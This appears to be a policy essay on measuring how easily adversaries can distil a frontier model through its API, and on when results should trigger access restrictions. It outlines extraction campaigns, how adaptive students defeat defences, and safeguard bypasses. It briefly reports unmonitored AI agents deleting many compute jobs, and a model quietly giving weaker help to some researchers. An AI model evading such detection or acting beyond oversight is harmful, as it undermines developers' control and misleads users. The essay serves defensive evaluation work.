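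The public cases probably make distillation look more reliable than it is, even if every accusation is true. Companies release the models that turned out well, and accusers pay most attention to those that come close to the frontier. If a company spent $3 million on a teacher's answers and its student got worse, it would probably discard the student without outsiders ever hearing of it.

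## Reading the results

When a team playing the adversary copies a capability, it shows that an adversary with the same budget, access and skills could do so. A failed attempt is much weaker evidence that no adversary could, because the team may have lacked money, skill or time.

### What a success and a failure are worth

Suppose the evaluators start with a 30% probability that the model is distillable, meaning that the chosen adversary could reach the level the institution cares about within its budgets. If the model is distillable, the exercise succeeds 60% of the time. If it isn't, the exercise still appears to succeed 5% of the time, perhaps because test questions leaked into the training data or one training run got lucky. In 1,000 exercises like this, the results would be:

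| | Exercise succeeds | Exercise fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model is distillable | 180 | 120 | 300 |
| Model is not distillable | 35 | 665 | 700 |
| Total | 215 | 785 | 1,000 |

If the attack succeeds, the probability that the model can be distilled rises to 84% (180/215). If it fails, the probability falls only to 15% (120/785), so a board that treated every failed attack as an all-clear would be wrong about once in every six or seven failures.

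If $s$ is the chance of success against a distillable model and $f$ is the false-alarm rate, a success multiplies the odds that the model is distillable by $s/f$, and a failure multiplies them by $(1-s)/(1-f)$. With $s = 0.6$ and $f = 0.05$, a success multiplies the odds by 12, while a failure divides them by only about 2.4.

The table shows how the probability changes with the strength of the team.

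| Chance of success against a distillable model | Probability after a failure | Probability after a success |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 27% | 63% |
| 40% | 21% | 77% |
| 60% | 15% | 84% |
| 80% | 8% | 87% |
| 95% | 2% | 89% |

Evaluators can be fairly confident in the defences if a very strong team fails to distil the model, but they learn almost nothing if a weak team fails. A weak team's failure lowers the estimated probability that a covert adversary could succeed only from 30% to 27%.

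The value of a success as evidence depends more on the false-alarm rate than on the team's success rate. With a team that succeeds 60% of the time, cutting false alarms from 5% to 1% raises the probability that a covert adversary could distil the model, given a success, from 84% to 96%. If false alarms rise to 15%, that probability falls to 63%. After a failure, it stays between 15% and 17% across all three false-alarm rates. An institution that expects its team to fail should therefore spend its money on a stronger team, and one that expects success should spend it on new test questions and repeated training runs.

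The starting probability matters too. An institution that starts at 60%, perhaps because it finds the suspected real cases convincing, would still be at 39% after a failure. Evaluators should record their starting figure before the exercise and publish $s$ and $f$, so that readers who disagree with the starting figure can redo the calculation.

Even a genuine success holds only under the exercise's assumptions. If the provider issued the team's accounts, the result does not show that a real adversary could open its own. If the provider also exempted those accounts from identity checks, the exercise did not test the checks. The evaluators should list every such concession beside the result.

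### Measuring the team's strength

The 60% above is an assumption, but the evaluators can replace it with a measurement by asking the same team to distil a model already known to be distillable. DeepSeek-R1 is a natural choice, because DeepSeek has published both the model and several student models trained on its answers. The evaluators would run R1 behind an imitation of the provider's API, with similar monitoring, and wouldn't tell the team which of its targets was the known case.

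The known case has to be distillable through the same interface. R1's published student models learned from its full reasoning. If the imitation API returns only summaries, somebody else must first show that a student model can learn the skill from summaries. Otherwise, if the team fails, the evaluators can't tell whether the team or the data was at fault.

A few trials give only a rough estimate of the team's success rate. If the team succeeds in six out of ten, the 95% confidence interval runs from 26% to 88%. With the same starting probability and false-alarm rate as before, a failure could then leave the probability that the model is distillable anywhere from 5% to 25%.

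Ten full trials would also be expensive. The training half is cheaper to repeat, but the team has to succeed at collection too. If the two are independent, a team that succeeds at each 80% of the time will succeed at both only 64% of the time.

The training team's skill alone can determine whether an exercise is reported as a success or a failure. In the tests of antidistillation sampling by Allouah and colleagues, a passive student scored 34% and an adaptive one 52% after learning from the same altered answers. If an institution had set its success threshold at 45%, only the team with the adaptive student would have reported success. Filtering out bad answers helped the passive student but left it well short of the adaptive one.

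Stopping a test too early can also make a defence look more effective than it is. Javaheri and colleagues trained half-billion-parameter student models on answers that antidistillation sampling had degraded at three strengths. After fine-tuning, these students did worse than one trained on normal answers. After reinforcement learning, the students from the two weaker settings had almost caught up, and they beat a student trained only with reinforcement learning. The damage lasted only at the strongest setting, which reduced the teacher's own accuracy by 86%. A team that stopped after fine-tuning would have wrongly concluded that the weaker settings worked.

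Libon and colleagues point out that this has happened across machine learning. Researchers tested defences against doctored images, imitation of artists' work and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its rules), using attackers who followed a fixed plan. Stronger attackers who adapted to the defences later broke them. This record is a good reason to assume a low success rate for any team whose strength nobody has measured.

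A second team helps if it works differently from the first. Two independent failures by teams that each succeed 60% of the time would lower the probability from 30% to 7%. If both teams use the same training recipe and the recipe is bad, the second failure adds little evidence.

Evaluators can estimate part of the false-alarm rate by training two copies of the best alternative to the distilled model, labelling one "distilled", and asking the graders whether it is better than the other. If the graders report a meaningful gain in 3 of 20 such comparisons, the grading alone produces false alarms about 15% of the time. This check won't detect test questions that leak through the teacher's answers, because neither copy was trained on those answers.

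### Combining the two tests

The evaluators can combine the results of the collection and training tests on one graph. They plot a curve from the training test, showing the student's gain over the best alternative against the number of useful tokens it trained on. They then mark how many tokens the team obtained in the collection test and read off the gain at that point.

The team's data can supply the curve only up to the amount the team collected. To extend the curve, the provider can run the team's remaining prompts through the same interface, with its summaries and refusals, but without closing any accounts.

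In a hypothetical example, the small group described earlier can make up to 300,000 requests of 15,000 tokens each. These would yield at most 4.5 billion tokens, of which perhaps 2.5 billion would be useful. The teacher scores 80, the best alternative scores 45, and the margin of error on each gain is 2 points.

| Useful tokens | Student's score | Gain | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 million | 44 | −1 | −3 to 1 |
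| 100 million | 47 | 2 | 0 to 4 |
| 500 million | 51 | 6 | 4 to 8 |
| 2.5 billion | 53 | 8 | 6 to 10 |

In the collection test, the evaluators plant 40 varied campaigns. The provider stops 28 of them after each has collected about 100 million useful tokens and misses the other 12, which collect 2.5 billion each. The adversary therefore gains 2 points in 70% of campaigns and 8 points in 30%, an average of 3.8.

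Averaging the tokens before reading the gain off the curve overstates the average gain. The mean campaign collects 820 million tokens, and the gain at that point on the curve is between 6 and 7 points. Because the curve flattens, the extra tokens from the missed campaigns raise the average amount of data far more than they raise the average gain.

The range should reflect the uncertainty in both tests. With 12 misses in 40, the true miss rate could plausibly be from 17% to 47%, which puts the average gain between 3.0 and 4.8 points. Allowing for the 2-point margin on the training results widens this to between about 1 and 7 points. This range is cautious because it assumes both tests err in the same direction.

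An average can hide the chance that the adversary gets a dangerous model, which matters most to a government institute. Suppose the skill becomes dangerous at a score of 50, and the student scores 47 if the campaign is stopped and 53 if it is missed. The adversary has about a 30% chance of being missed and so getting a dangerous model, but the average gain of 3.8 points would give a score of 48.8, which looks safe.

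The graph also shows what a new defence would achieve. Anthropic reports that its own defences cut the data collected by 90 to 99%. The same reduction would leave the missed campaigns with 25 million to 250 million tokens. A 99% cut would eliminate the 8-point gain. A 90% cut would leave about 4 points, assuming the curve is straight between the measured points on a logarithmic scale. But Anthropic's figure covers only extraction that it detected, so a new defence might cut less from the missed campaigns.

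The evaluators should also mark on the curve how far a patient adversary would get by the institution's deadline. An adversary collecting 5 million useful tokens a week would reach 100 million in 20 weeks, 500 million in about two years and 2.5 billion in nearly ten years.

### From small students to large ones

Few evaluators can afford to train a student as large as a real adversary's, so they have to extrapolate from smaller ones. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, provide the most systematic evidence on how a student improves with size and data. They trained models with between 143 million and 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens. They then fitted a formula for the student's loss, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text. In outline,

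$$L_S = L_T + g\left(\frac{a}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{b}{D^{\beta}}\right)^{\gamma},$$

where $L_S$ is the student's loss, $L_T$ is the teacher's loss, $N$ is the number of parameters in the student, and $D$ is the number of tokens it learns from. The constants $a$, $b$, $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ come from the experiments. The factor $g$ depends on the teacher's loss and on how it compares with the loss the student would reach by ordinary training on the same amount of text. The formula's predictions were within about 1% of the measured loss, even for stronger models than the ones used to fit it.

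A small student can mislead an evaluator because more data shrinks only one of the two terms in the brackets. If $\gamma$ is 1, the size term is 0.8 and the data term is 0.2, even unlimited data would remove only a fifth of the bracketed total. The evaluator would see the curve flatten and might conclude that the adversary needs few tokens or gains little from them, when a larger student would have kept improving.

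A stronger teacher can also make a student worse. Busbridge and colleagues call this the capacity gap, and trace it to the difference in how well the teacher and student can learn. A frontier model's answers may therefore fail to teach a very small student, even if they would help a larger one.

They also found that ordinary training overtakes distillation given enough data, but that larger students need more data before this happens. This too suggests that tests with small students understate what a serious adversary would gain. Such tests could also overstate the gain, because a large base model may already have the skill, which would raise the best alternative's score and leave less for the teacher to add.

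The formula can't predict the result of an exercise. Its students learned from scratch and saw the teacher's full probabilities for every token, whereas an adversary starts from a capable base model and usually gets only text. The smallest training sets had a few billion tokens, which is about the most the small group could collect. The formula also predicts loss on general English web text, and a small change in loss could accompany a large change in the ability to write working code or attack a network. None of the students were trained with reinforcement learning, which can change which student performs best.

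Evaluators can still use the method of varying size and data separately and testing each prediction on a larger model. Suppose students with 3 billion and 10 billion parameters gain 2 and 4 points from the same data. If each 3.3-fold increase in size adds another 2 points, a student with about 33 billion parameters should gain 6. The evaluators should write that prediction down before training the larger student. If it gains 6, they have some reason to extrapolate one step further. If it gains 1 or 12, they should report results only for the sizes they tested.

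Results can change abruptly with the size of the student model. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) describes a student with 1.7 billion parameters that learned from a teacher's branching attempts at problems. The researchers varied the number of examples, the length of training and the share of examples written by the base model, but the student never caught up with its teacher. Training more of its parameters helped only a little. A student with 4 billion parameters outperformed the teacher. The experiment did not involve covert API access.

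### False successes

A student model can sound like its teacher without learning much from it. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on a broad mixture of up to 150 million tokens, mostly ChatGPT's answers and the conversations around them. Crowd workers rated about 70% of these students' outputs as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. But on tests of general knowledge, factual questions and programming, the students did no better than their base models, and sometimes worse.

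In one example, a student model explained the difference between two machine-learning algorithms. Its answer had the same layout as ChatGPT's, with an overview, a list and a summary, but its content was completely wrong. Raters who don't know the subject can easily miss such errors. GPT-4's ratings followed the same pattern as the crowd workers', so replacing the raters with a model would not have solved the problem.

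Narrow imitation worked much better than broad imitation. Training the student on 6,000 generated pairs of factual questions and answers brought it close to ChatGPT on that kind of question. Gudibande and colleagues also found that a stronger base model helped far more than more imitation data did.

Later work has weakened the pessimistic conclusion of "The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs" (2023), but not its warning about human ratings. Base models are now much stronger, and teacher models write out reasoning that a student can learn from. Distilling R1 also used roughly 4 billion tokens, about 27 times as many as the largest set in the 2023 paper. R1's students did well on difficult mathematics, where a confident tone doesn't raise the score.

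A control student can help separate style from ability. Allouah and colleagues trained one student on only questions and final answers, and it improved very little, so learning what a final answer looks like doesn't explain the much larger gain from training on summaries of reasoning. For tasks such as writing a report, a better control would be a student trained on fluent answers with deliberately poor content. If graders prefer that student's answers to the base model's, their scores partly reflect style.

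A gain on a short test may not carry over to long tasks. A student model can learn to solve one programming problem from a worked answer, but building a large program also requires it to keep track of earlier decisions and notice its own mistakes. Javaheri and colleagues expect distillation to work for long programming tasks too, but did not test this.

Evaluators should therefore test the student on tasks of increasing length. Suppose the results look like this:

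| Time the task would take a skilled person | Best alternative | Student | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 70% | 80% | 95% |
| 1 hour | 40% | 46% | 85% |
| 8 hours | 10% | 10% | 60% |

The student has closed 40% of the gap on ten-minute tasks and none of it on day-long tasks. An institution worried about quick answers to dangerous questions should take the first row seriously. The last row matters more to an institution worried about an autonomous attack on a company network, although further reinforcement learning on long tasks might still improve the student's results there.

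### Stating the result

A result needs an expiry date because the model, the API and the best alternative all change. Defences can also vary between products and from week to week. According to rud.is, the defences Anthropic tested for its August report covered only Claude Fable 5 at that point. One of them shortens the text Claude writes between tool calls. A bug limited its effect on one deployment surface for a few days after launch, so a test during those days would have given a different result from one a week later.

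The evaluators should also name every route they did not test, because readers may otherwise assume that the result covers it. This template uses the hypothetical small group:

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Adversary | Five people with three months and a mid-sized open-weight base model. The test team succeeded in 6 of 10 trials on a model known to be distillable. |
| Budgets | 100,000 prompts, 300,000 requests and $45,000 for access |
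| Interface | The public API on 1 December 2026, which returns answers and reasoning summaries but no token probabilities |
| Baseline | 45 points, from reinforcement learning and the best open-weight teacher, measured in December 2026 |
| Gain with uncertainty | About 4 points on average, with a range of 1 to 7. The gain was 2 points in stopped campaigns and 8 in missed ones, and the provider missed 12 of 40. |
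| Untested routes | Cloud platforms, resellers and use of the teacher as a grader |
| Expiry date | 1 April 2027, or earlier if the provider changes the model, the API or its defences, or if a stronger open-weight model appears |

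## Deciding when the results should restrict access

An exercise can measure what an adversary would gain, but the institution must still decide whether that gain justifies turning honest customers away. It should make most of this decision before the exercise begins by setting a trigger, which is a result that would oblige it to restrict access.

### Why the trigger should come first

Once the scores are in, everyone involved knows what they stand to lose from each decision. A developer with a launch two weeks away will easily find reasons to discount an alarming result, such as that the team was unusually skilled or the test was too easy. These reasons are sometimes right, which makes it hard to tell an honest correction from an excuse. thezvi argues that companies should honour the thresholds they set even when they think a particular case shouldn't count, because that is the purpose of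 a commitment.

The best argument against fixed triggers is that they cover only what people thought of in advance. An exercise designed around hacking might produce a student model that is unexpectedly good at biology, and no trigger would apply. Anthropic removed prespecified tests from its safety policy in 2024 partly for this reason. In the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, the company explains that predefined tests may miss new risks or be stricter than the danger warrants, and that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand. Anthropic has also had to revise its broad thresholds. It changed the one for automated AI research in April 2026 and again in July, and the one for novel chemical and biological weapons in May.

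These reasons justify leaving room for judgement, but mainly for judgement that adds caution. A board should be free to restrict access after a result nobody foresaw. Once the trigger has been met, the board should be able to waive the restriction only on grounds it listed beforehand, such as proof that the test questions leaked, and the restriction should stay in place while the board checks whether those grounds apply. The trigger should be defined as an outcome, such as completing an attack on a simulated company network, so that evaluators can improve the test without having to revise the commitment.

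Companies still need some flexibility to relax their rules, because people who can never loosen a rule will write a weak one. thezvi accepts this, but wants a much higher bar for changes that a company makes in response to a pending event.

### Weighing the harm against the cost

The institution should restrict access when

$$p \times m \times L > C,$$

where $p$ is the chance that the adversary succeeds in a given period, $m$ is the share of the resulting harm that would not happen anyway, $L$ is the harm, and $C$ is the cost of the restriction over the same period. The figures in the examples below are invented.

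Suppose a developer worries that a rival will copy its model's general programming ability. From the exercise, the developer estimates that the rival has a 60% chance of succeeding within a year. A good copy would cost the developer $400 million in lost sales, but the rival would be selling a decent programming model anyway, so $m$ is only 20%. The expected loss is $0.6 \times 0.2 \times \$400$ million, or $48 million. Admitting only vetted customers would cost $500 million in sales, so it wouldn't be worth doing even if $m$ were 100%. Showing customers less of the model's reasoning might cost $10 million, which would pay for itself if it cut the rival's chance of success by more than 12.5 percentage points.

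A government would probably use a smaller $L$ for the same case, because part of the developer's loss is a gain to customers who get a cheaper model. The government might still count part of the loss, since Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* argues that copying undermines the income that pays for frontier research in the United States.

Now suppose a government institute worries about a student that can break into company networks. The chance of success is 30%, and attackers with such a student would do $20 billion of damage in a year. The institute expects an open-weight model to match the student's skill three months after the student is ready. Distillation therefore adds danger for three months of the year, which makes $m$ 25% and the expected harm $1.5 billion. Refusing hacking questions from unvetted customers would cost $300 million, so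 the institute should recommend it.

The answer changes as the open-weight model catches up:

| When an open-weight model has the skill | $m$ | Expected harm from distillation | Worth $300 million to prevent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months after the student | 50% | $3 billion | Yes |
| 3 months after | 25% | $1.5 billion | Yes |
| 1 month after | 8% | $500 million | Yes |
| 2 weeks after | 4% | $230 million | No |
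| Already, and attackers could do 98% of the damage with it | 2% | $120 million | No |

The UK institute estimates that open models trail closed ones by four to seven months in cyber capabilities. An adversary that starts when the teacher is released and needs three months to collect the data and train would be ready one to four months before an equivalent open model, so in practice $m$ would be roughly between 8% and 33%. According to rud.is, GLM 5.3 is as capable as Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic's restricted model. If that were true of hacking, $m$ would already be close to zero. Evaluators can settle the question for their own case by running the open model on the same simulated attack.

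Every developer can also use a small $m$ to justify not restricting access, by arguing that an adversary would copy another developer's model. Suppose three companies sell models that are equally easy to distil. If only one restricts access, its $m$ is 2%, and it would spend $300 million to prevent $120 million of harm. If all three restrict access, they spend $900 million in total and prevent $1.5 billion of harm. Evaluators should therefore report $m$ both for the developer acting alone and for all the leading developers acting together.

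Anthropic's policy partly guards against this reasoning. If the company relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risk from other companies' models, its chief executive can't approve the risk report without the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees. The company must also acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms.

Nobody can estimate $L$ precisely, but the rule can still narrow the argument. In the hacking example, blocking the questions is worthwhile if the damage would exceed

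$$\frac{C}{p \times m} = \frac{\$300 \text{ million}}{0.3 \times 0.25} = \$4 \text{ billion}.$$

A board that can't say whether the damage would be $10 billion or $40 billion can still act.

Rearranging the rule also gives the trigger. With the other figures fixed in advance, the restriction is worthwhile once $p$ exceeds $C/(m \times L)$, which is 6% here. The institution could then commit to blocking hacking questions within seven days if the exercise puts $p$ at 6% or more. It also has to decide whether to apply this threshold to the best estimate of $p$ or to its highest plausible value. If it chooses the highest plausible value, and a missed campaign always yields a dangerous student, the provider would have to catch all of 49 independent test campaigns to avoid the restriction. An institution that adopts this standard but funds fewer than 49 campaigns will end up restricting access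 whatever the results.

### The cost of waiting for proof

A provider that closes an account by mistake can reopen it, but it can't take back answers the model has already given. When Anthropic disclosed the first three campaigns in February 2026, the companies behind them had already obtained 16 million exchanges.

Suppose the first exercise meets the trigger, and the developer wants to run a second, twelve-week exercise before it acts. In the hacking example, blocking the questions for those twelve weeks would cost about $70 million. If an adversary finished collecting its data in that time, the additional harm would be $5 billion (25% of $20 billion). Waiting is therefore cheaper only if the chance of an adversary finishing in those weeks is below 1.4%. The developer should normally restrict access first and run the second exercise while the restriction is in force.

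If an adversary has already collected most of what its student can learn from a teacher, closing the API cuts off honest customers and prevents little. Evaluators should estimate how much data has probably left already and count only the part of $p$ that a restriction could still prevent. The best time to run an exercise is before general release, with a small group of customers and the API's planned defences in place.

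### A ladder of restrictions

Developers have many options between open sale and total secrecy. The table lists seven, roughly from mildest to most severe, each with an exercise result that would justify it.

| Restriction | Result that would justify it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Show less reasoning | Students trained on the reasoning customers can see gain much more than students trained on shorter summaries | Customers find it harder to check answers |
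| Verify customers | The campaigns that escaped detection used false names or resold accounts, and the provider catches most campaigns when it knows who the customer is | Delay, loss of privacy, and exclusion of people without the right documents |
| Cap volume | The student gains little until it has more data than almost any honest customer needs | Large customers have to ask for exemptions |
| Block one domain | The student passes the danger threshold in one skill, but stays below it when the evaluators remove that domain from its training data | Honest specialists lose a useful tool |
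| Admit only vetted users | The student still passes the threshold after training on answers from permitted domains | Most customers lose the model |
| Delay release | The student passes the threshold now, but a better defence or a repair to the vulnerable systems is a few months away | Everyone loses the model for a time |
| Keep the model internal | The team collects enough data even through vetted accounts, and the expected harm exceeds the value of all outside use | The public gets no direct benefit, and the developer alone holds the capability |

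The evaluators should test a restriction before recommending it. A cap on query volume, for example, won't protect a narrow skill that a student model can learn from 10,000 examples, and blocking hacking questions won't help if the student learns to attack networks from ordinary programming answers.

No restriction reduces the adversary's chance to zero, so the institution should compare what would be left. These invented figures continue the hacking example:

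| Restriction | Adversary's chance | Remaining expected harm | Cost of restriction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | $1,500 million | $0 | $1,500 million |
| Verify customers | 20% | $1,000 million | $100 million | $1,100 million |
| Block hacking questions | 8% | $400 million | $300 million | $700 million |
| Admit only vetted users | 3% | $150 million | $1,200 million | $1,350 million |

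Vetted access passes the simple rule, because it would prevent $1,500 million of harm and cost $1,200 million. But blocking hacking questions has a much lower total, because moving from there to vetted access would prevent another $250 million of harm and cost another $900 million. The simple rule is useful for deciding whether to restrict access at all, and comparing totals is useful for deciding how.

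### Models that developers have held back

Developers have already used several of these restrictions, though not because of a distillation exercise. A leak revealed Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026, and Anthropic later offered it only to selected organisations. In a draft announcement quoted by Fortune (2026), the company described the model as far ahead of any other in cyber capabilities. It planned to give defenders early access so they could strengthen their software before attackers had similar tools. Wider access would depend on whether Anthropic could build good enough safeguards, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

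Less than three months later, Anthropic released one new model in two forms. It put Claude Fable 5 on general sale with extra safeguards, and released Claude Mythos 5, which has the same weights but fewer of those safeguards, to a small group of trusted partners. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) attributes this decision to the model's powerful capabilities, and says the extra safeguards block tasks in high-risk domains such as biology and cybersecurity.

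Distillation plays a smaller role in this case. Anthropic lists classifiers for distillation attempts among the new safeguards that "enable us to safely release" Fable 5. In Anthropic's apps, requests that trigger these classifiers go to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic therefore treats blocking distillation as part of a safe release, but the evaluations in the system card include no test of how good a copy an adversary could train.

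Anthropic has kept another model, "Model 2", entirely internal. Its August risk report describes the model as somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 and says staff use it heavily for programming and generating data. Anthropic told Axios (*Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026) that Model 2 is one of the exploratory versions it routinely trains without intending to release them. thezvi guesses at other possible reasons, including that the model is too specialised or too dangerous, or that releasing it would speed up other developers. The case is poor evidence that anyone has withheld a model to prevent copying. The same Axios article reports that OpenAI slowed the release of Astra because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities.

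The most abrupt restriction came on 12 June 2026, three days after the launch of Fable 5, when the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic employees. To comply, Anthropic had to switch both models off for every customer. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern, which the company understood to be a way of bypassing Fable's safeguards. Anthropic had seen the technique find a few minor, previously known software flaws, and said that other public models could find them without any bypass. In the terms of the rule, it was arguing that $m$ was close to zero. It also called the order disproportionate (Stan, 2026, *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5*).

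A published trigger would have helped both sides in that dispute, because they could have argued about whether the technique met it. Anthropic has since proposed a severity scale for such bypasses, so that developers and governments can describe them consistently. A similar scale for distillation might run from a student model that copies the teacher's style to one that can carry out a dangerous task that the best open model can't.

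### Distillability is not yet a condition of release

No published safety framework appears to make release depend on how easily an adversary could distil the model. Anthropic's policy sets thresholds for two kinds of chemical and biological weapons work, for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings and for automated research, but none of them mentions distillation. The policy recommends that developers of dangerous models argue convincingly that people won't cause catastrophes by using their products or stealing their weights. An adversary who collects outputs to distil a model is using the product, so a strict reader could apply this recommendation to distilled copies, but the policy leaves this unclear.

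An earlier version explicitly committed Anthropic to protecting models at its second safety level against distillation attacks. The company removed the commitment in October 2024, explaining that models at that level had not reached potentially harmful capabilities. It said distillation remained a concern for more capable models, but it did not add the commitment to its current thresholds.

Anthropic's August report shows that the company measures its defences against distillation. According to rud.is, Anthropic described them as "not yet highly robust" against deliberate bypass when Fable 5 was already on sale. A developer can therefore run a good test and publish a worrying result without having promised to act on it.

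No US bill of 2026 appears to make distillability a condition of release either. Much of the policy debate is about punishing the companies that copy. Just Security proposes trade restrictions on DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, then, if necessary, targeted sanctions, and finally exclusion from the US financial system. It argues that a provider's own defences amount to triage, because a company that gets past them faces almost no penalty. Such penalties are a serious alternative to restricting honest customers, but they require evidence about the harm, and an exercise could supply some of that evidence.

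### The case against restricting access

Restrictions fall mostly on people who have done nothing wrong. Fortune (2026) reports that, in Anthropic's early data, up to 5% of Fable 5 sessions had at least one request sent to the weaker model. Anthropic admitted that some harmless requests would be blocked at first. Those affected include security staff, whose questions resemble an attacker's. If a restriction stops them from repairing a flaw, the resulting damage belongs in $C$ along with the lost sales. Vetted access reduces this harm for large organisations, but a volunteer who maintains widely used free software may not pass the vetting or know that it exists.

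Hiding a restriction creates another problem, because customers can't appeal against a restriction they don't know about. Fable 5 originally gave less effective help to people developing frontier models, and Anthropic didn't tell them. This safeguard was separate from the one against distillation. Anthropic hid it because attackers can probe a visible safeguard, so a visible one has to be more robust and takes longer to build. After an outcry, the company apologised and made the safeguard visible, as Willison (2026) recounts in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*. A developer can tell customers that a restriction applies without revealing how its detector works.

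Another objection is that outsiders can't find faults in a model they can't use. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, warn that outside researchers understand models least when only the developer uses them. Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, either. rud.is describes an incident at Anthropic in which unmonitored agents had access to very sensitive computing resources and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Staff learned about the agents only from the damage. By contrast, an outside tester from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found several new weaknesses in Anthropic's internal monitoring during three weeks of attacking it. A developer that withdraws a model from the public should therefore have to keep it open to independent evaluators.

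Restrictions can also concentrate power. Stix and colleagues argue that a company with the best model can use it to automate research and pull further ahead, so it may reduce outside access for competitive reasons. Such a company could gain economic and political power without outsiders noticing. The concern is practical because nobody outside Anthropic can buy Model 2. Thezvi reports that it scored 62.8% on a test of how well models can substitute for the company's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5.

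This objection is strong against keeping a model internal but weak against verifying customers or capping volume, which leave nearly everyone with access. A developer that withholds a model because a copy would be dangerous should also accept limits on its own use. Stix and colleagues recommend rules on which staff may use such models and for what, a board to oversee internal use, and disclosure to government agencies. The institution should also include the harm from concentrated power in $C$, even though any figure for it will be a guess.

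A developer might want its exercise to produce an alarming result, because evidence that rivals can easily copy its model would give it a respectable reason to shut them out, charge more for vetted access and ask the government to sanction them. It might equally want a reassuring result so that it can launch on time. The direction of the bias probably depends on whether the developer expects to earn more from selling the model or from using it privately. Outsiders can't correct for a bias when they don't know its direction, so they need an evaluator with no stake in either result.

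Finally, restricting access could push a state-backed laboratory towards stealing the weights. rud.is notes that better defences against distillation and stricter identity checks make theft relatively more appealing, and Anthropic's current security standard doesn't cover state attackers with newly discovered software flaws. A state-backed laboratory would presumably want the weights anyway, so this is a better argument for improving security at the same time than for leaving the API open. If the evaluators expect a restriction to increase the risk of theft, they should subtract that increase from the restriction's benefit.

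### Who should run the exercise and who should decide

An outside evaluator should run the exercise, with the developer supplying access, traffic records and complete outputs. If the exercise tests whether a dangerous skill can be distilled, a government institute is usually the best choice, because it can store the student model securely and may have intelligence about real adversaries. If the concern is commercial, an independent testing organisation would be enough. A competing developer should never run the exercise, because it would end up with a dataset it could use to distil the model.

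Anthropic's rules for choosing outside reviewers of its risk reports are a good starting point for choosing the evaluator. The reviewing organisation can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the individuals involved can't have close personal relationships with anyone who works there. Anthropic also says reviewers should not be teams whose income and reputation depend entirely on working with it and similar companies. In a distillation exercise, the evaluator should also get the same fee whatever it finds and be free to publish its conclusions without the developer's approval.

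Independent review can change the conclusion. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR had no complaint about how Anthropic's February risk report presented the available evidence. But METR said that, on that evidence alone, it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion that the catastrophic risk from automated research was very low. METR also considered evidence that appeared after the report.

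The review has to be automatic. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can demand an outside review of a risk report, but thezvi points out that it had not done so for the August report. The policy requires an outside review only when a model passes the threshold for automated AI research and the public version of the report leaves out important information. An institution that treats distillation as a serious risk should commission the exercise on a fixed schedule, and again before any major release.

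The evaluator should report whether the result meets the trigger, and someone else should decide what follows. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the company's scaling policy, normally make the final decision about deployment. This is quick, but it gives a large role to the person most responsible for the company's revenue. It would be safer to let either of them impose a restriction immediately but allow only the board's independent members to waive or lift one. Where the harm would fall mainly on the public, as with attacks on hospitals or power networks, a government body with legal authority should have the final say and publish its reasons, leaving out only details that would help an attacker.

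### Restoring access

The institution should write down the conditions for lifting a restriction on the day it imposes it. Just Security makes a similar recommendation for sanctions, each step of which it wants governments to pair with clear conditions for easing the pressure. For access to a model, any of these would be a reasonable condition:

- An open-weight model reaches the same dangerous skill, so that $m$ falls almost to zero.
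- The developer introduces a better defence, and a new exercise puts the adversary's chance below the trigger.
- Reviewers find an error that invalidates the original result.

Anthropic's policy already has a version of the open-model condition. If the company has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it promises to delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. This makes sense for a company that can't control its competitors, but it also means a careless competitor can end the delay.

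Every restriction should expire after a fixed period, perhaps 90 days, unless the decision-makers renew it on the basis of new evidence. Otherwise a developer that benefits from the restriction can keep it by never running another exercise. Renewal should be easy when the danger remains, since repeating the training test on the latest open models may be enough to show that it does.

Access should return in stages. A developer might admit vetted security teams, then verified businesses, then everyone, running a collection test at each stage. To avoid switching access on and off whenever an estimate moves slightly, it could wait to restore access until the adversary's chance of success falls to half the trigger level, which would be 3% in the hacking example. Individual customers need a faster way to regain access. If a provider blocks a university laboratory because its benchmark runs look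 like distillation, a person should review the case within a few days and restore the account if the laboratory's explanation is credible.
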